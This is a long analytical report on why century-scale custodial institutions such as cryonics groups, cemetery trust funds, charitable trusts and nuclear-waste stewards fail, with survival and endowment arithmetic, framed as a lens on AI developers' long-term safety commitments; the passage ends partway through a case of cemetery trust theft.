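# Why long-term custodial institutions fail and what that implies for century-scale AI safety promises

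## Custodial promises and how they can fail

A custodial promise is an organization's commitment to keep something safe for others over a long time. Cemeteries promise to tend graves, and gene banks promise to keep seeds alive. Cryonics organizations promise to keep their members' bodies frozen until medicine might revive them. Governments promise to guard buried radioactive waste, and trustees promise to spend a dead donor's money as the donor wished. The organization is the custodian, and the person or group it acts for is the beneficiary, who may be dead, unborn or otherwise unable to complain. A century-scale promise either has no end date or must hold for about a hundred years to serve its purpose.

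Some of these promises have held for centuries, while others failed within a few years. This record has recently become relevant to AI because two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have made safety promises with no end date. Whether the history of cemeteries and seed vaults applies to AI companies depends on what their promises have in common, starting with the order of events.

### Payment first, duty later

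An ordinary buyer can inspect the goods and, if they are bad, refuse to pay or go to court. A custodian is usually paid first and does the work later, often when the person who paid is no longer around to check it.

Prepaid funerals are a small, well-documented case. Haneman (2022), in *Prepaid Death*, recounts how Gladys Bohn arranged and paid for her funeral at eighty-five, choosing the casket, the shoes and the dress. She died at ninety-six, and her family found her body in a hospital gown inside a Styrofoam box. Her relatives saw that the promise had been broken, but relatives in that position may be unable to sue. As a rule, only the parties to a contract can enforce it, and the customer is dead. American courts disagree on whether survivors may enforce the contract in the customer's place. If the funeral home closes before the customer dies, the whole payment may be lost unless the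 contract lets another provider take it over. Promises to maintain a grave or keep a body frozen extend the same arrangement from a decade to a century or more, by which time the relatives who might have noticed a breach are dead too.

A charitable trust serves a broad purpose and generally lacks the named beneficiaries who, in a private trust, can watch the trustees and take them to court. English common law therefore gave that job to the Crown's attorney general, and American states inherited the arrangement, according to The ALI Adviser, a site that publishes extracts from the American Law Institute's restatements of the law. A state attorney general can investigate, demand documents and ask a court to step in, but cannot overrule trustees on matters within their discretion.

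A Missouri case shows how little room this leaves for anyone else to sue. According to Ott Law, plaintiffs complained that the trustee of the Axtell trust had never run the trust's farm as a stock ranch or helped the children of two counties pay for higher education. The trust company and the attorney general both asked for dismissal. The state's supreme court agreed with them that only the attorney general, or someone with a "special interest" in the trust, could sue. It did not rule on the complaint itself.

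The standard economic explanation of why so many custodians are nonprofits comes from the legal scholar Henry Hansmann. He argued that when customers cannot judge what they are paying for, they prefer an organization whose owners cannot pocket the savings from doing the job badly. According to a reply on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), information gaps have narrowed, since applicants can now learn a good deal from university rankings, and dentists mostly work for profit even though their patients can judge very little. The reply puts more weight on a sense of purpose, both in why founders choose the nonprofit form and in why nonprofits then do well. That may be right about universities, but it explains much less about custodians, because customers who have died cannot consult a ranking and a custodian can lose its sense of purpose.

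### Five ways to fail

A custodial promise can fail in five ways:

- The money runs out: funds that the custodian has managed honestly no longer cover the cost of the duty.
- The money is taken: an owner, a trustee, an outsider or a government diverts the funds to some other use.
- The purpose changes: the custodian survives and stays solvent, but gradually or suddenly stops serving the end for which its founders set it up (mission drift).
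- Nobody takes over: the people or the organization doing the work die, retire or close, and no successor accepts the duty.
- The thing itself is destroyed: war, fire, broken equipment or neglect ruins what the custodian was supposed to protect.

One failure often causes another. National Prearranged Services, an American seller of prepaid funerals, told customers it would hold their money in trust and then diverted it. Haneman puts the number of victims at 97,000, and six people went to prison. A customer of such a firm might see a funeral home that would not provide the promised funeral, but the cause was theft, and better investment returns would not have fixed it.

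Changes of purpose are harder to recognize than theft or fire. The fullest account of them comes from the National Research Council's *Long-Term Institutional Management of U.S. Department of Energy Legacy Waste Sites* (2000), a study of land contaminated by American nuclear weapons production. A mission can change by official decision, or informally, when staff put their effort into whatever their employer rewards and neglect duller duties. Long custodial work is especially prone to informal change because it is repetitive.

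The council pairs this with what it calls the "atrophy of vigilance". Its example is the oil tanker *Exxon Valdez*. More than 8,000 tankers had passed in and out of the port of Valdez, Alaska, over more than a decade without a catastrophe. On the night of March 23, 1989, a third mate had control of the ship, and the Coast Guard staff on duty were not watching their radar, which was already weaker because of earlier cost-cutting. The long run of safe passages may have helped cause the accident. When money is tight, organizations protect what they regard as their core work, and monitoring that has never found anything looks like a good place to save money.

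A law does not remove these risks. The US Congress can repeal any statute it has passed, or leave it in force without funding it. A custodian that depends on yearly appropriations can therefore run out of money even when the economy is booming and every official involved means well. Congress can also rewrite a statute with little debate. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 was a carefully negotiated compromise over where to bury spent reactor fuel, but within ten years Congress had made two major changes to it through last-minute amendments that were barely debated.

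Rules about who governs a custodian help with some of the five failures and can worsen others. The essay *Building Biostasis Organizations to Last* (2026) compares two American cryonics organizations. Alcor's board members choose their own successors, while the Cryonics Institute's board is elected by the organization's members. A self-perpetuating board like Alcor's is hard for outsiders to capture, but nobody can vote it out if it goes wrong. An elected board answers to the members, but only about 15% of the Cryonics Institute's members vote, so a small organized group might take over the board and redirect the assets.

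### The chance of lasting a century

Suppose a custodian has the same chance of failing in every year, and call this annual failure risk h. It gets through one year with probability 1 − h. To last n years it must get through each of them in turn, so the chances multiply:

chance of lasting n years = (1 − h)^n

Small differences in h matter enormously over a century.

| Annual failure risk | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 50 years | Lasts 100 years |
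|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 78% | 61% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

A promise with a 1% risk of failure each year is more likely than not to fail within a century, though most people would accept that annual risk from a bank or an employer.

The best data on how long organizations last concern companies. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) followed more than 25,000 publicly traded North American firms between 1950 and 2009 and found that a firm's risk of disappearing was roughly the same at any age. Counting only firms that both appeared and disappeared in that period gave a half-life of about seven years, which is too low because it leaves out firms that still existed at the end. Including those firms gave a risk of about 5.8% a year, or a half-life of about twelve years. At that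 rate, around three firms in a thousand would reach their hundredth year.

Those figures do not apply directly to custodians. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1% of the "deaths" and bankruptcy for only 4.5%. The buyer may take on all of a merged firm's duties, so a company's death does not necessarily break its promises. A company can also abandon a promise and stay in business for decades. Company mortality is therefore a useful warning about the order of magnitude of the risk, but a poor estimate of h for any particular custodian.

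The formula also assumes that the risk is constant and that each year is independent of the last. Researchers have challenged the first assumption. Some find that young organizations fail more often because they lack experience and relationships. Others find that organizations are safer at the start, while the founding money lasts, or that the risk rises with age as rules accumulate and the world changes. Daepp and colleagues treat these as modest departures from a constant rate, though they also note signs that more firms survive to old age than a constant rate would predict. For custodians, the independence assumption is weaker. An underfunded year leads to skipped maintenance, which makes the next year more dangerous, and a clean record can itself raise the risk through the atrophy of vigilance.

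Another problem is that nobody knows h. Suppose half of all custodians have a 0.1% annual risk of failure and the other half 3%. The average risk is 1.55%, which the formula converts to a 21% chance of lasting a century. But about 48% of the group would survive, nearly all of them from the safer half. An outsider choosing a custodian at the start cannot tell which half it belongs to, and a good record takes a very long time to become informative. *Building Biostasis Organizations to Last* points out that Alcor had been operating for 54 years by 2026. An organization with a 0.1% annual risk would last that long 95% of the time, and one with a 1% risk 58% of the time. Half a century of survival therefore rules out very high annual risks but does little to distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

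Lists of very old institutions are even weaker evidence. The same essay counts over 33,000 Japanese businesses more than a century old in 2019, and notes that 70 of the 85 institutions that have lasted over 500 years are universities. Neither number can be turned into a failure rate without knowing how many businesses and universities were founded. The essay criticizes management books for studying only successes, then concludes from a list of survivors that nonprofits and family firms last longest. That may be true, but testing it requires counting the institutions that failed.

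### How much money a permanent duty needs

Many custodians rely on an endowment, a sum of money (the principal) invested so that its returns pay for a duty indefinitely. Cemeteries' perpetual care funds, which California calls endowment care funds, work this way.

Let C be the cost of the first year's work, paid at the end of that year, r the yearly return on the investments and g the yearly growth of costs. A fund of size F earns rF in the first year and pays out C. Next year's bill will be larger by the fraction g, so the fund must also have grown by g to be as well placed as before. That requires rF − C = gF, and so:

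F = C/(r − g)

If upkeep costs $1,000 in the first year, returns are 5% and costs grow by 3% a year, the custodian needs $50,000 to pay for it indefinitely. If costs grow by 4%, it needs $100,000, and at 4.5% it needs $200,000. The required sum grows without limit as cost growth approaches the rate of return. When the two are equal, no finite sum is enough, because the fund must reinvest its entire return to keep pace with rising costs and has nothing left to pay for the work.

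A fund that is too small can look healthy for decades. With the same 5% return and 3% cost growth, a fund that starts with $40,000 instead of $50,000 earns $2,000 in the first year, pays $1,000 and ends up larger. Its balance keeps rising for 58 years, to about $108,000, then falls quickly and runs out in the 84th year. The people who set the fund's size would almost certainly have died before the balance began to fall.

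Real returns also vary from year to year, so r should be lower than the expected return. Campbell and Martin (2025), in *Sustainability in a Risky World*, asked how much an investor can spend without expecting welfare to decline over time. The answer lies between the riskless interest rate and the expected return, and exactly halfway in a standard model where the value of risky investments drifts upward with random shocks. If, after inflation, safe bonds pay 1% and the endowment's portfolio is expected to return 5%, the halfway rule allows spending of 3% a year. A duty costing $1,000 a year in constant prices then requires an endowment of about $33,000, rather than the $20,000 implied by the expected return.

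### The AI promises

This report considers three kinds of AI promise. The first is to keep model weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained AI model and allow it to be run again. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) covers every model the company has released publicly and, from then on, every model it puts to significant internal use. The second is to keep control with a body that has a safety purpose. At OpenAI this is a nonprofit foundation. At Anthropic it is a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from the shareholders and elects a majority of the board. The third is to keep up safety work that costs money or delays products. Anthropic calls its safety policy voluntary and ties it to the company's view of best practice as AI develops, so the content of the promise can change while its name stays the same. Few of these promises have a stated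 duration. The promise about weights comes closest, with a minimum term of "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company", which could be five years or two hundred.

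## Cryonics organizations that thawed their patients and those that survived

Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after legal death, in the hope that later medicine can repair and revive them. No one has revived a cryonics patient or knows how to.

The patients lie in liquid nitrogen at −196°C, inside vessels built like large thermos flasks. Heat leaks in and boils the nitrogen away, so somebody has to keep topping it up. The steel vessel Alcor uses can hold four bodies and five heads, and it loses ten or eleven liters a day, according to *The Allocation of Long Term Care Costs at Alcor* (Merkle, 2012). If a cryonics organization lets a vessel run dry even once, the people inside thaw and decompose, and refilling it cannot undo the damage, whereas a cemetery can resume tending a grave after five years of neglect.

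### The Chatsworth vault

Three American organizations handled the first freezings in the 1960s. Cryo-Care Equipment Corporation, in Phoenix, belonged to Ed Hope, a wigmaker who gave up after about two years because he saw no profit in it. Curtis Henderson, a lawyer, headed the Cryonics Society of New York, and Robert Nelson, a television repairman, headed the Cryonics Society of California. Money was short, and storage depended on ongoing payments from relatives. Families generally paid for a year or two and then stopped, according to Song and Dever's *Brain Freeze*.

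The standard account of what happened next comes from Perry (1992), who talked to most of the people involved and believes his dates are right to within a year or two. He writes from inside the field, and his article appeared in the magazine of Alcor, which had good reason to set itself apart from the early failures. *Failed Futures, Broken Promises, and the Prospect of Cybernetic Immortality* (Shoffstall, 2016), a sociology dissertation, provides a partial check. It draws on court depositions and the notes of Nelson's mortician, but also relies on Perry's article and Alcor's files. The two accounts agree on the main events but sometimes differ on dates and causes.

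Marie Phelps-Sweet, Helen Kline and Russ Stanley, three members of Nelson's society, died between August 1967 and September 1968. Nelson had them frozen but had no capsules, so they lay in dry ice at Joseph Klockgether's mortuary, south of Los Angeles. Phelps-Sweet and Kline had left almost no money, and the society appealed for donations. Stanley had paid between $5,000 and $10,000 in advance for his freezing and storage. According to Shoffstall, Nelson was spending that money on a storage vault without telling him.

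Klockgether did not want three bodies on his premises indefinitely. A capsule from Phoenix containing a fourth patient, Louis Nisco, provided a makeshift solution. Nisco's daughter, Marie Bowers, had refinanced her house and car to have him frozen and still owed Hope $1,100. Nelson offered to clear the debt if she moved her father to his care. He and Klockgether had the capsule cut open, took Nisco out, and spent most of a night fitting all four people inside, some head first and some feet first, before a welder resealed it. Perry dates this to March 1969 and Shoffstall to May 1970. The bodies must have warmed considerably during the work, though Klockgether maintained that they stayed frozen.

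On May 15, 1970, workers lowered the capsule into an underground vault that Nelson had bought at a cemetery in Chatsworth, a suburb of Los Angeles. The vault was concrete, twenty feet long and ten feet wide, with a hatch. The year before, Nelson had told an interviewer that his facility cost about $40,000 and could take fifteen or twenty people, in units like those in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. But Shoffstall writes that it lacked the electricity to run the pumps that kept a vacuum in the capsules' walls. Without that vacuum, the nitrogen boiled off much faster.

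The relatives of the four had stopped paying. Nelson later stated in a court document that he maintained their capsule for another year and a half anyway. Perry concludes that Nelson quietly let them thaw by about the end of 1971.

A second capsule came from New York already holding Steven Mandell, a student who had died at twenty-four. Nelson opened it and added Mildred Harris, who had died in 1970, and Genevieve de la Poterie, an eight-year-old who had died of cancer in January 1972. He had frozen Genevieve without charge because her parents could not afford it. Harris's sons paid him $15,000 for their mother's capsule and long-term care, and another $6,000 to have their father dug up and frozen. According to Klockgether's notes, no one ever froze the father, and Shoffstall could not establish what became of the money.

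Around mid-1974 someone found that this second capsule had failed and had been without nitrogen for what Nelson's side called "a long interval". The three people inside had already thawed, but Nelson testified that he refilled the capsule and kept it going for several more years.

The families could not see any of this. In 1973 Terry Harris, one of the two sons, visited the vault, which he thought "very pretty inside", and fixed a brass plaque to each of its two capsules, one for his mother and one for his father. His mother was in one capsule with two strangers, the other held the four people Nelson had abandoned in 1971, and his father was in neither. Both capsules were welded steel cylinders, so a visitor would have had to cut them open to check the contents.

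Nelson took two more patients, a six-year-old boy in 1974 and Pedro Ledesma in 1976, and put them in a third capsule. The boy's father took over its maintenance and dealt directly with the nitrogen supplier. When the capsule was opened in April 1979, it still worked and the boy's body was in good condition, but Nelson's operation was over and both patients were removed. That brought the number of people stored and thawed at Chatsworth to nine. Reporters found the vault soon afterwards, and Nelson told them, "It didn't work. It failed. There was no money."

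Lack of money only partly explains the failure. Nelson accepted people who could not pay, which no custodian can do for long without another source of income. But Stanley and the Harris brothers had paid, and Nelson did not set their money aside for the people it was meant to protect. The early cryonics societies had no rule requiring him to, and no one inspected his accounts.

Nelson also undercut more honest competitors. In a 1981 interview in the newsletter Cryonics, Henderson recalled telling families that storage would cost $150 to $200 a month, after which Nelson would offer it for $50. Henderson was a rival with a grievance, but Perry independently records that Nisco and Mandell ended up with Nelson because his rates were lower. When customers cannot inspect the service, a custodian who does not intend to provide it can charge less than one who does.

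Some people in the field were suspicious of Nelson's storage company by December 1969, about two years before the first four patients are thought to have thawed. That month, the New York society's magazine ran an editorial asking the company how many bodies it held and what condition they were in. Cryonics reprinted the editorial after the scandal and noted that people and groups who could have read it had kept referring families to Nelson without investigating.

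### Who paid for Chatsworth

Clara Dostal's children began the lawsuit to recover more than $2,000 they had spent on her transfer to Nelson's vault, which never took place. Marie Bowers and the Harris brothers joined them. In 1981, after a five-week trial, a Los Angeles court found against Nelson for fraud, and against both Nelson and Klockgether for intentionally causing emotional distress.

The awards totaled $928,594, of which $528,594 was against Nelson and $400,000 against Klockgether. Klockgether's insurer paid his share. Nelson had no insurance and little wealth. He contested the judgment on procedural grounds and, according to Perry, paid only about $18,000 in lawyers' fees. Shoffstall also found that Nelson had paid none of the damages.

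All the money that anyone is known to have recovered from the verdict came from the insurer of a mortician who had mostly been helping out. The case also shows how little a court can do for a beneficiary such as a cryonics patient. The court compensated a few relatives years after the loss, and those who sued were the ones who happened to have contracts, receipts and the energy for a long case.

### New York and New Jersey

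The Cryonics Society of New York also lost all its patients but faced no comparable lawsuit. It kept them above ground and, in Perry's judgment, looked after them reasonably well. Relatives had to supply the capsule and pay for storage. If they stopped paying, the society transferred the body and capsule, usually to a relative, and left the thawing to the recipient. One patient's storage ended after his son moved to Australia and no longer wanted to pay.

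This arrangement was honest, and it protected the society legally, because the society had never promised to keep anyone whose family had stopped paying. But that made no difference to the person in the capsule. If a promise to keep someone frozen for a century depends on relatives continuing to pay, it lasts only as long as they stay interested.

Arranging funding in advance did not solve the problem either. Steven Mandell took out a $10,000 life insurance policy to pay for his freezing, but he died within the two years during which the insurer could contest it, and the insurer refused to pay. Henderson and two colleagues covered most of his costs for about four years. Clara Dostal signed a contract setting aside $20,000 from her estate. After she died, her daughter, who was the executor, faced large medical bills and proposed monthly payments instead. Henderson declined and referred the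 family to Nelson. In both cases, someone with other uses for the money controlled it when it was needed.

Perry and Shoffstall differ over how the New York operation ended. In November 1973 Beverly Greenberg, the society's vice-president, died while sleeping in the storage building near her father's capsule. Perry writes that her surviving relatives had no interest in cryonics or in making the payments, so her father was reburied. In Shoffstall's account, the investigation into her death led officials to the capsule, which held her father and one other man. They cited a zoning violation and ordered Henderson to remove the bodies within fifteen days or pay $1,000 a day. Both accounts may be true. If the order was decisive, even better-funded patients would have needed a new building within fifteen days, and the society had already been evicted once from a cemetery.

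The New Jersey case had a devoted relative and ample money. Nicholas DeBlasio, a New York policeman, took his wife Ann out of the New York society's care in 1971 and, with Nelson's help, built a small vault for her in a cemetery in Butler, New Jersey. A second patient, a woman from California, later joined her in the capsule. After Nelson's society folded, DeBlasio carried on alone.

A design fault in DeBlasio's capsule made it lose nitrogen faster and made the loss harder to detect. To speed up large deliveries, someone had fitted uninsulated steel pipes that let nitrogen flow in without opening the lid. The pipes also conducted heat in, which boiled off more nitrogen and caused ice to build up over the lid. The capsule had no gauge for temperature or nitrogen level, so the only way to check it was to break the ice and open the lid. The visits came seven weeks apart, and by then the capsule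 was nearly empty. DeBlasio also opened it to look at his wife, whom he could see because the patients stood upright.

In August 1978 someone broke the ice with a hammer or a similar tool and damaged the vacuum jacket. A friend helped repair it, and dry ice preserved the patients in the meantime. After more trouble, the bodies had partly thawed and decomposed by about May 1979. DeBlasio had the capsule repaired again and put the bodies back. When it failed again in July 1980, he gave up and had them buried. According to Perry, Mike Darwin, a cryonics technician who helped clear the capsule, blamed the loss on poor judgment rather than a shortage of money.

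A gauge would have cost very little compared with the vault. DeBlasio lacked a second person whose job was to ask why the lid kept freezing, and an organization that had seen the problem before.

### Sixteen losses and one survivor

Perry counts seventeen documented freezings through 1973, names or describes each, and finds that all but one failed. Seven of these people thawed at Chatsworth (the other two there were frozen later) and two in the New Jersey vault. The remaining seven were returned to their families and buried, some within weeks and others after several years. Shoffstall also counts seventeen, for a slightly different period, and agrees that only one is still frozen.

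The seventeen cases are less independent than they look. Seven of the losses came from two capsules at Chatsworth, and one man was responsible for both capsules. The patients also started with different prospects. The first on the list had been embalmed and had spent two months in a mortuary refrigerator before she was frozen. Even allowing for both problems, the annual failure risk for a cryonics patient in 1970, whatever its exact value, was far higher than any in the previous section's table.

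James Bedford, a psychology professor who died of cancer on January 12, 1967, was the exception. Nelson's society froze him, but his wife and son took him away six days later. *Dear Dr. Bedford* (Darwin, 1991), an open letter to the patient, gives the fullest account of his next twenty-four years.

| Years | Where Bedford was | Why he left |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 to about 1969 | Cryo-Care, Phoenix | The owner was leaving the business and the capsule worked badly |
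| About 1969 to 1976 | Galiso, an equipment maker in southern California | Galiso's insurer threatened to withdraw coverage |
| 1976 to 1977 | Trans Time, a cryonics company near Berkeley | The family objected to the rising cost |
| 1977 to 1982 | With the family, latterly in a rented storage unit | Nitrogen deliveries were difficult and expensive |
| From 1982 | Alcor and its sister company | Still in Alcor's care |

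Money helped keep Bedford frozen. He left $100,000 for research into low-temperature preservation, and other relatives went to court over it. Darwin writes that by 1973, defending and maintaining his freezing had cost nearly $250,000. Few of the other families could have paid such costs for even one year.

But Bedford's survival depended even more on someone taking over each time an arrangement broke down. His wife, Ruby, and his son, Norman, did this for fifteen years. Norman towed the capsule up and down California in a rented trailer. Five years of good care persuaded Ruby that Alcor might last, so she left instructions to give it permanent custody, which Norman did in 1987, after her death. By then the money Bedford had left had long since run out, and one of Alcor's directors was personally covering most of the cost.

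Bedford's preservation also depended partly on luck. His capsule was once in such poor condition that the only sign of nitrogen inside was frost on the vent tube. When Alcor staff opened his last sealed capsule in 1991, they found unmelted water ice that Nelson had said was packed around Bedford on the day he died. The ice is good evidence that he never warmed to 0°C, but it cannot rule out partial warming, and everyone who reported it had a stake in the result.

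Perry argues from the early failures that only people who have arranged to be frozen themselves should look after cryonics patients or pay for their care, because they will fight hardest. Bedford's case does not fit this rule. Ruby and Norman Bedford looked after him because he had asked them to, though they did not really believe that cryonics would work, and Ruby chose cremation for herself. Beverly Greenberg believed in cryonics completely and wanted it for herself, but when she died at the storage building she had made no arrangements that would outlast her. Commitment clearly mattered in both cases, but it protected the patient only while the committed person was alive and able to act, unless that person had found a successor.

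### What the survivors changed

Alcor was founded in 1972 and the Cryonics Institute in 1976. Both were young when the earlier organizations collapsed, and both changed how patients paid.

The main change was to collect the whole cost of storage at the start. Song and Dever describe this as adapting the endowment model that cemeteries use for graves, and medieval donors had endowed priests to pray for them on a similar principle. A member typically buys life insurance that names the cryonics organization. When the member dies, the insurer pays the organization a lump sum. The organization uses part of it for the procedure and invests part to pay for storage indefinitely. Relatives no longer receive a monthly bill, so they cannot end the patient's storage by failing to pay.

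Alcor also separated the storage money from its own by putting each patient's lump sum into a legally independent Patient Care Trust. Alcor buys the nitrogen, maintains the vessels and bills the trust, which reviews each bill before paying. Merkle, a member of Alcor's board, says the trust does not pay for public relations, or for lawsuits over whether someone's arrangements were valid. Those suits tend to arise soon after a death, when relatives want the money back. If the trust had to fight them, one badly prepared case could consume the funds of everyone already in storage. Under such rules, Nelson could not have spent Russ Stanley's money on a vault without someone else's approval.

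In 2011 the trust held about $7 million and spent about $170,000 on 107 patients, 71 of whom had only their heads preserved. That was 2.4% of the fund, slightly above its 2% target. At that level of spending, the trust would have needed $8.5 million to meet the target.

Alcor's 2% spending target leaves room for bad markets. Merkle assumes that shares return about 7% a year after inflation, so a fund that spends 2% should grow by about 5%. A fund that spends 4% should also grow in an average year, but its bills would stay the same when markets fell. After several bad years, those bills might take 7% or 8% of the smaller fund, which would then shrink even in an average year. With a safe return of 1% and an expected return of 7%, the halfway rule from the previous section would allow spending of 4%, twice Alcor's target. That margin depends on the 7% figure, which comes from the history of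 American shares, and a fund that must last a century may not earn such returns.

Alcor's *Problems Associated with Cryonics*, a disclosure page last updated in April 2022, puts the trust at more than $18 million and the number of patients at about 200. Merkle had expected the trust to take twenty years to pass $18 million without any additions. It took eleven, but new patients had brought new money. The amount per patient rose from about $65,000 to $90,000, while American consumer prices rose by more than a quarter. If the cost of care per patient rose in line with prices, the trust was spending about 2.3% of its value a year in 2022, roughly the same share as before. The total also includes buildings and equipment, which can pay for nitrogen only if they are sold.

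Preserving only the head gives an organization another way to cope with a shortfall, because ten heads fit in the space of one body. Perry reports that staff saved several patients whose funding had run out by converting them to head-only storage, and that none of the early failures involved a head-only patient. The second fact proves little, because cryonicists introduced the method in 1976, after most of the failed freezings had taken place. Relatives can also refuse head-only storage. In 1983 the relatives of Samuel Berkowitz, a patient at Trans Time, turned down an offer to keep his head frozen for free and had him buried.

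The third change is that, according to Alcor, all its directors and most of its staff have arranged to be frozen themselves. Because they will one day depend on their successors as today's patients depend on them, they have a personal reason to keep the trust solvent and the building secure. This is a better safeguard than Nelson's customers had, but it is imperfect, because living members may gain more from spending on better procedures for future patients than from building up reserves for people already in storage.

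These changes do not remove the legal risks. Alcor lost its liability insurance in the 1980s and its landlord threatened to evict it, so it raised almost all the money for its own building in cash. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that California's health department refused to issue permits for people who wanted their bodies frozen until a judge ruled the refusal illegal. An appeals court upheld the legality of cryonics in 1992. Two years later, Alcor still lost a patient in court, although it had the money to keep her frozen and wanted to. She had been frozen in 1990 but turned out to have left a will saying she did not want this, and a judge ordered her burial over her husband's objections.

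### Who chooses the board

Alcor's board chooses its own new members, while the Cryonics Institute's board is elected. Max More, Alcor's chief executive in the mid-2010s, criticizes both approaches to succession in *Building Biostasis Organizations to Last*.

More argues that Alcor's self-perpetuating board preserves knowledge but doesn't guarantee good decisions. Directors tend to choose people like themselves. Half of the board are lawyers, he writes, which leaves it short of experience in management and communication. The board also makes little use of its group of advisers, from which it usually draws new directors.

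The Cryonics Institute has the opposite weakness. Because so few members vote, outsiders could try to win control, and they have more reason to try as the assets grow. Only lifetime members and people who have been members for at least three years can vote, and they must have arranged to be frozen. More thinks this helps only somewhat, because a lifetime membership is inexpensive.

He proposes a board that mixes self-selected and elected directors. On a board of seven, four directors would choose their own successors and members would elect the other three. On a board of nine, the split would be five to four. The self-selected majority would protect the organization from a takeover, and elections would bring in people the majority might never have chosen. The elected directors could object to a bad decision but could not block one the majority had agreed on.

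More also makes an exception for organizations that only store patients. He thinks a self-perpetuating board may suit them better, because most of the people they serve will be frozen and unable to vote. Elections make a board answer to living members, whose interests only partly overlap with those of the patients, and the patients may eventually outnumber the voters. Under either system, the patients depend on directors they did not choose and cannot remove.

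Half a century of experience is not enough to show which way of choosing directors is better, because there are only two organizations and both are still operating. Their early patients were in more danger from unpaid bills and faulty capsules than from how the directors were chosen, and both organizations had dealt with the bills.

### What fifty years has tested

Alcor turned fifty in 2022, and the Cryonics Institute did in 2026. The previous section showed that a record of this length cannot distinguish a custodian with a 1% annual risk of failure from one with a 0.1% risk. The evidence for cryonics is even weaker, because for much of that time there were few patients to lose. In 1982 Alcor had four people in storage, in a rented 1,600-square-foot industrial unit. Nearly half of its roughly 200 patients in 2022 had arrived since 2011, so the average patient had been there for far less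 than fifty years.

The trust has also not had to rely on its investments alone. Alcor has gained members in almost every year, and they pay dues while alive and bring in a lump sum when they die. It had just over 1,400 members in 2022 and expects many of them to help in a financial crisis. This support makes Alcor stronger, but it depends on people continuing to join. The trust would be harder to sustain if recruitment stopped and its investments had to cover everything, including staff and rent, for decades. The underfunded endowment described earlier shows that a fund's balance can rise for more than fifty years and still be too small.

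The patients paid to be revived as well as stored, and the trust is supposed to help with both, but no one can estimate the cost of revival. Merkle reports that serious discussions of how to divide costs leave revival out because people cannot agree on what future medicine will charge. He expects compound growth to cover it eventually, whatever the price. Over a century, $90,000 per patient would become about $12 million if the fund grew by 5% a year after inflation, but only about $240,000 at 1%. Whether the fund could pay for revival may therefore depend on the growth rate, and nothing in the first fifty years shows which rate is closer to the truth.

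## Cemetery trust funds that were stolen

Unlike the early cryonics societies, American cemetery owners must set their customers' money aside, and some of the funds they hold are nearly a century old. In 2004 the buyers of three cemetery groups began stealing from those funds soon after taking over.

### Two funds under one owner

A for-profit cemetery makes its money by selling graves, but it has to keep cutting the grass after it has sold the last one. Nearly every state therefore requires the owner to keep a perpetual care fund. In Michigan, as DBusiness' *The Grave Robbers* explains, part of the price of every plot goes into this fund. State law forbids the owner from spending the principal.

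A separate fund holds customers' advance payments for a casket, a burial vault or the digging of the grave. Most states required sellers to put between 70% and 100% of these payments in trust, according to *R.I.P. Off* (Yeoman, 2008), an investigation for the magazine of AARP, an organization for older Americans. Money leaves this fund whenever a customer dies, so a withdrawal is not suspicious in itself, whereas the care fund's principal should never shrink.

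The owner has no right to spend either fund. But in the three cases of 2004, the owner could choose which bank or broker held the money, and a buyer acquired that power with the land. A dishonest buyer therefore needed very little money of his own. He could close the deal with a short-term loan or a promise to pay within days, move the trust money to a cooperative broker, and use it to pay the lender or the seller.

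### The Michigan purchase

The 28 Michigan cemeteries included Woodlawn in Detroit, where the civil rights activist Rosa Parks is buried. A Canadian company, the Loewen Group, had bought them in the 1990s. When Loewen ran into financial trouble, Craig Bush, the lawyer who had handled its Michigan purchases, ended up with the cemeteries. Customers complained about his management, state auditors began examining his books in 2003, and he decided to sell.

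The buyer was Clayton Smart, an Oklahoma oil and gas speculator who had gone bankrupt in 1988 and had never run a cemetery. The main early account is Parloff's *Stealing from the dead*, which Fortune published in 2007, when most of the accusations were still untested. It gives the price as $35 million, mostly in promissory notes, while DBusiness gives $31 million plus more than $6.5 million of debt. The cemeteries' trust funds held $61 million, far more than either figure.

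There were plenty of signs that Smart could not pay. One of his partners, a convicted forger, later testified that Deutsche Bank had considered financing the purchase but pulled out after checking the buyers' backgrounds. Smart's side then sent Bush a copy of a $100 million federal certificate, a denomination that does not exist. Bush's lawyer, Sherry Katz-Crank, recognized it as a fake. She says she raised it at a meeting with the state's cemetery commissioner, who showed little reaction. Smart's application also named a general manager whom Tennessee had banned from the funeral business.

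The commissioner approved the sale on August 17, 2004. Katz-Crank said this was because the state wanted Bush out and saw Smart as a white knight. She had worked for the seller, so she had reason to shift attention to the regulator, but her account fits the speed of the approval.

Bush and Smart signed two days later, and no money changed hands. State lawyers later traced the transfers that followed through bank records. On August 25 Bush had $2.4 million wired from three of the trusts to a company he controlled, although he no longer owned the cemeteries. On August 31 Smart asked LaSalle Bank, which held the trust money, to send $12 million to his personal account at Smith Barney, a brokerage owned by Citigroup. Bush received $6.6 million from that account the same day. In all, Bush received about $22 million of the cemeteries' money.

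The broker was Mark Singer, who had handled Bush's accounts at his previous firm and brought them to Smith Barney. FINRA, which polices American brokers, found that Smart had bought the cemeteries with their own trust funds (*Citigroup Pays $1.5 Million for Supervisory Failures Related to Elaborate Scheme*). Citigroup accepted the findings without admitting or denying them.

Much of the remaining money went into companies connected to Smart and his associates. Quest Minerals and Exploration, which received at least $20 million, owned oil and gas leases with a market value of $106,000. Its president, the 78-year-old aunt of Smart's wife, lived in a run-down mobile home and told investigators that Smart had given her papers to sign. Another $25 million went to a firm registered to Carter Green, the man behind the forged certificate. Smart also used the trusts' hedge fund investments as security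 for a personal credit line of $24 million.

Michigan put the total loss at up to $70 million, about 31% of all the cemetery trust money in the state. That loss is more than the trusts held at the time of the sale, probably because Smart also failed to make over $9 million in required deposits.

### Forest Hill

On December 23, 2004, Smart bought Forest Hill, a group of cemeteries and funeral homes in Memphis, Tennessee, that had been in business since 1888. FINRA found that he used Michigan trust money for this purchase too, so money from the first set of cemeteries helped him get control of Forest Hill's funds.

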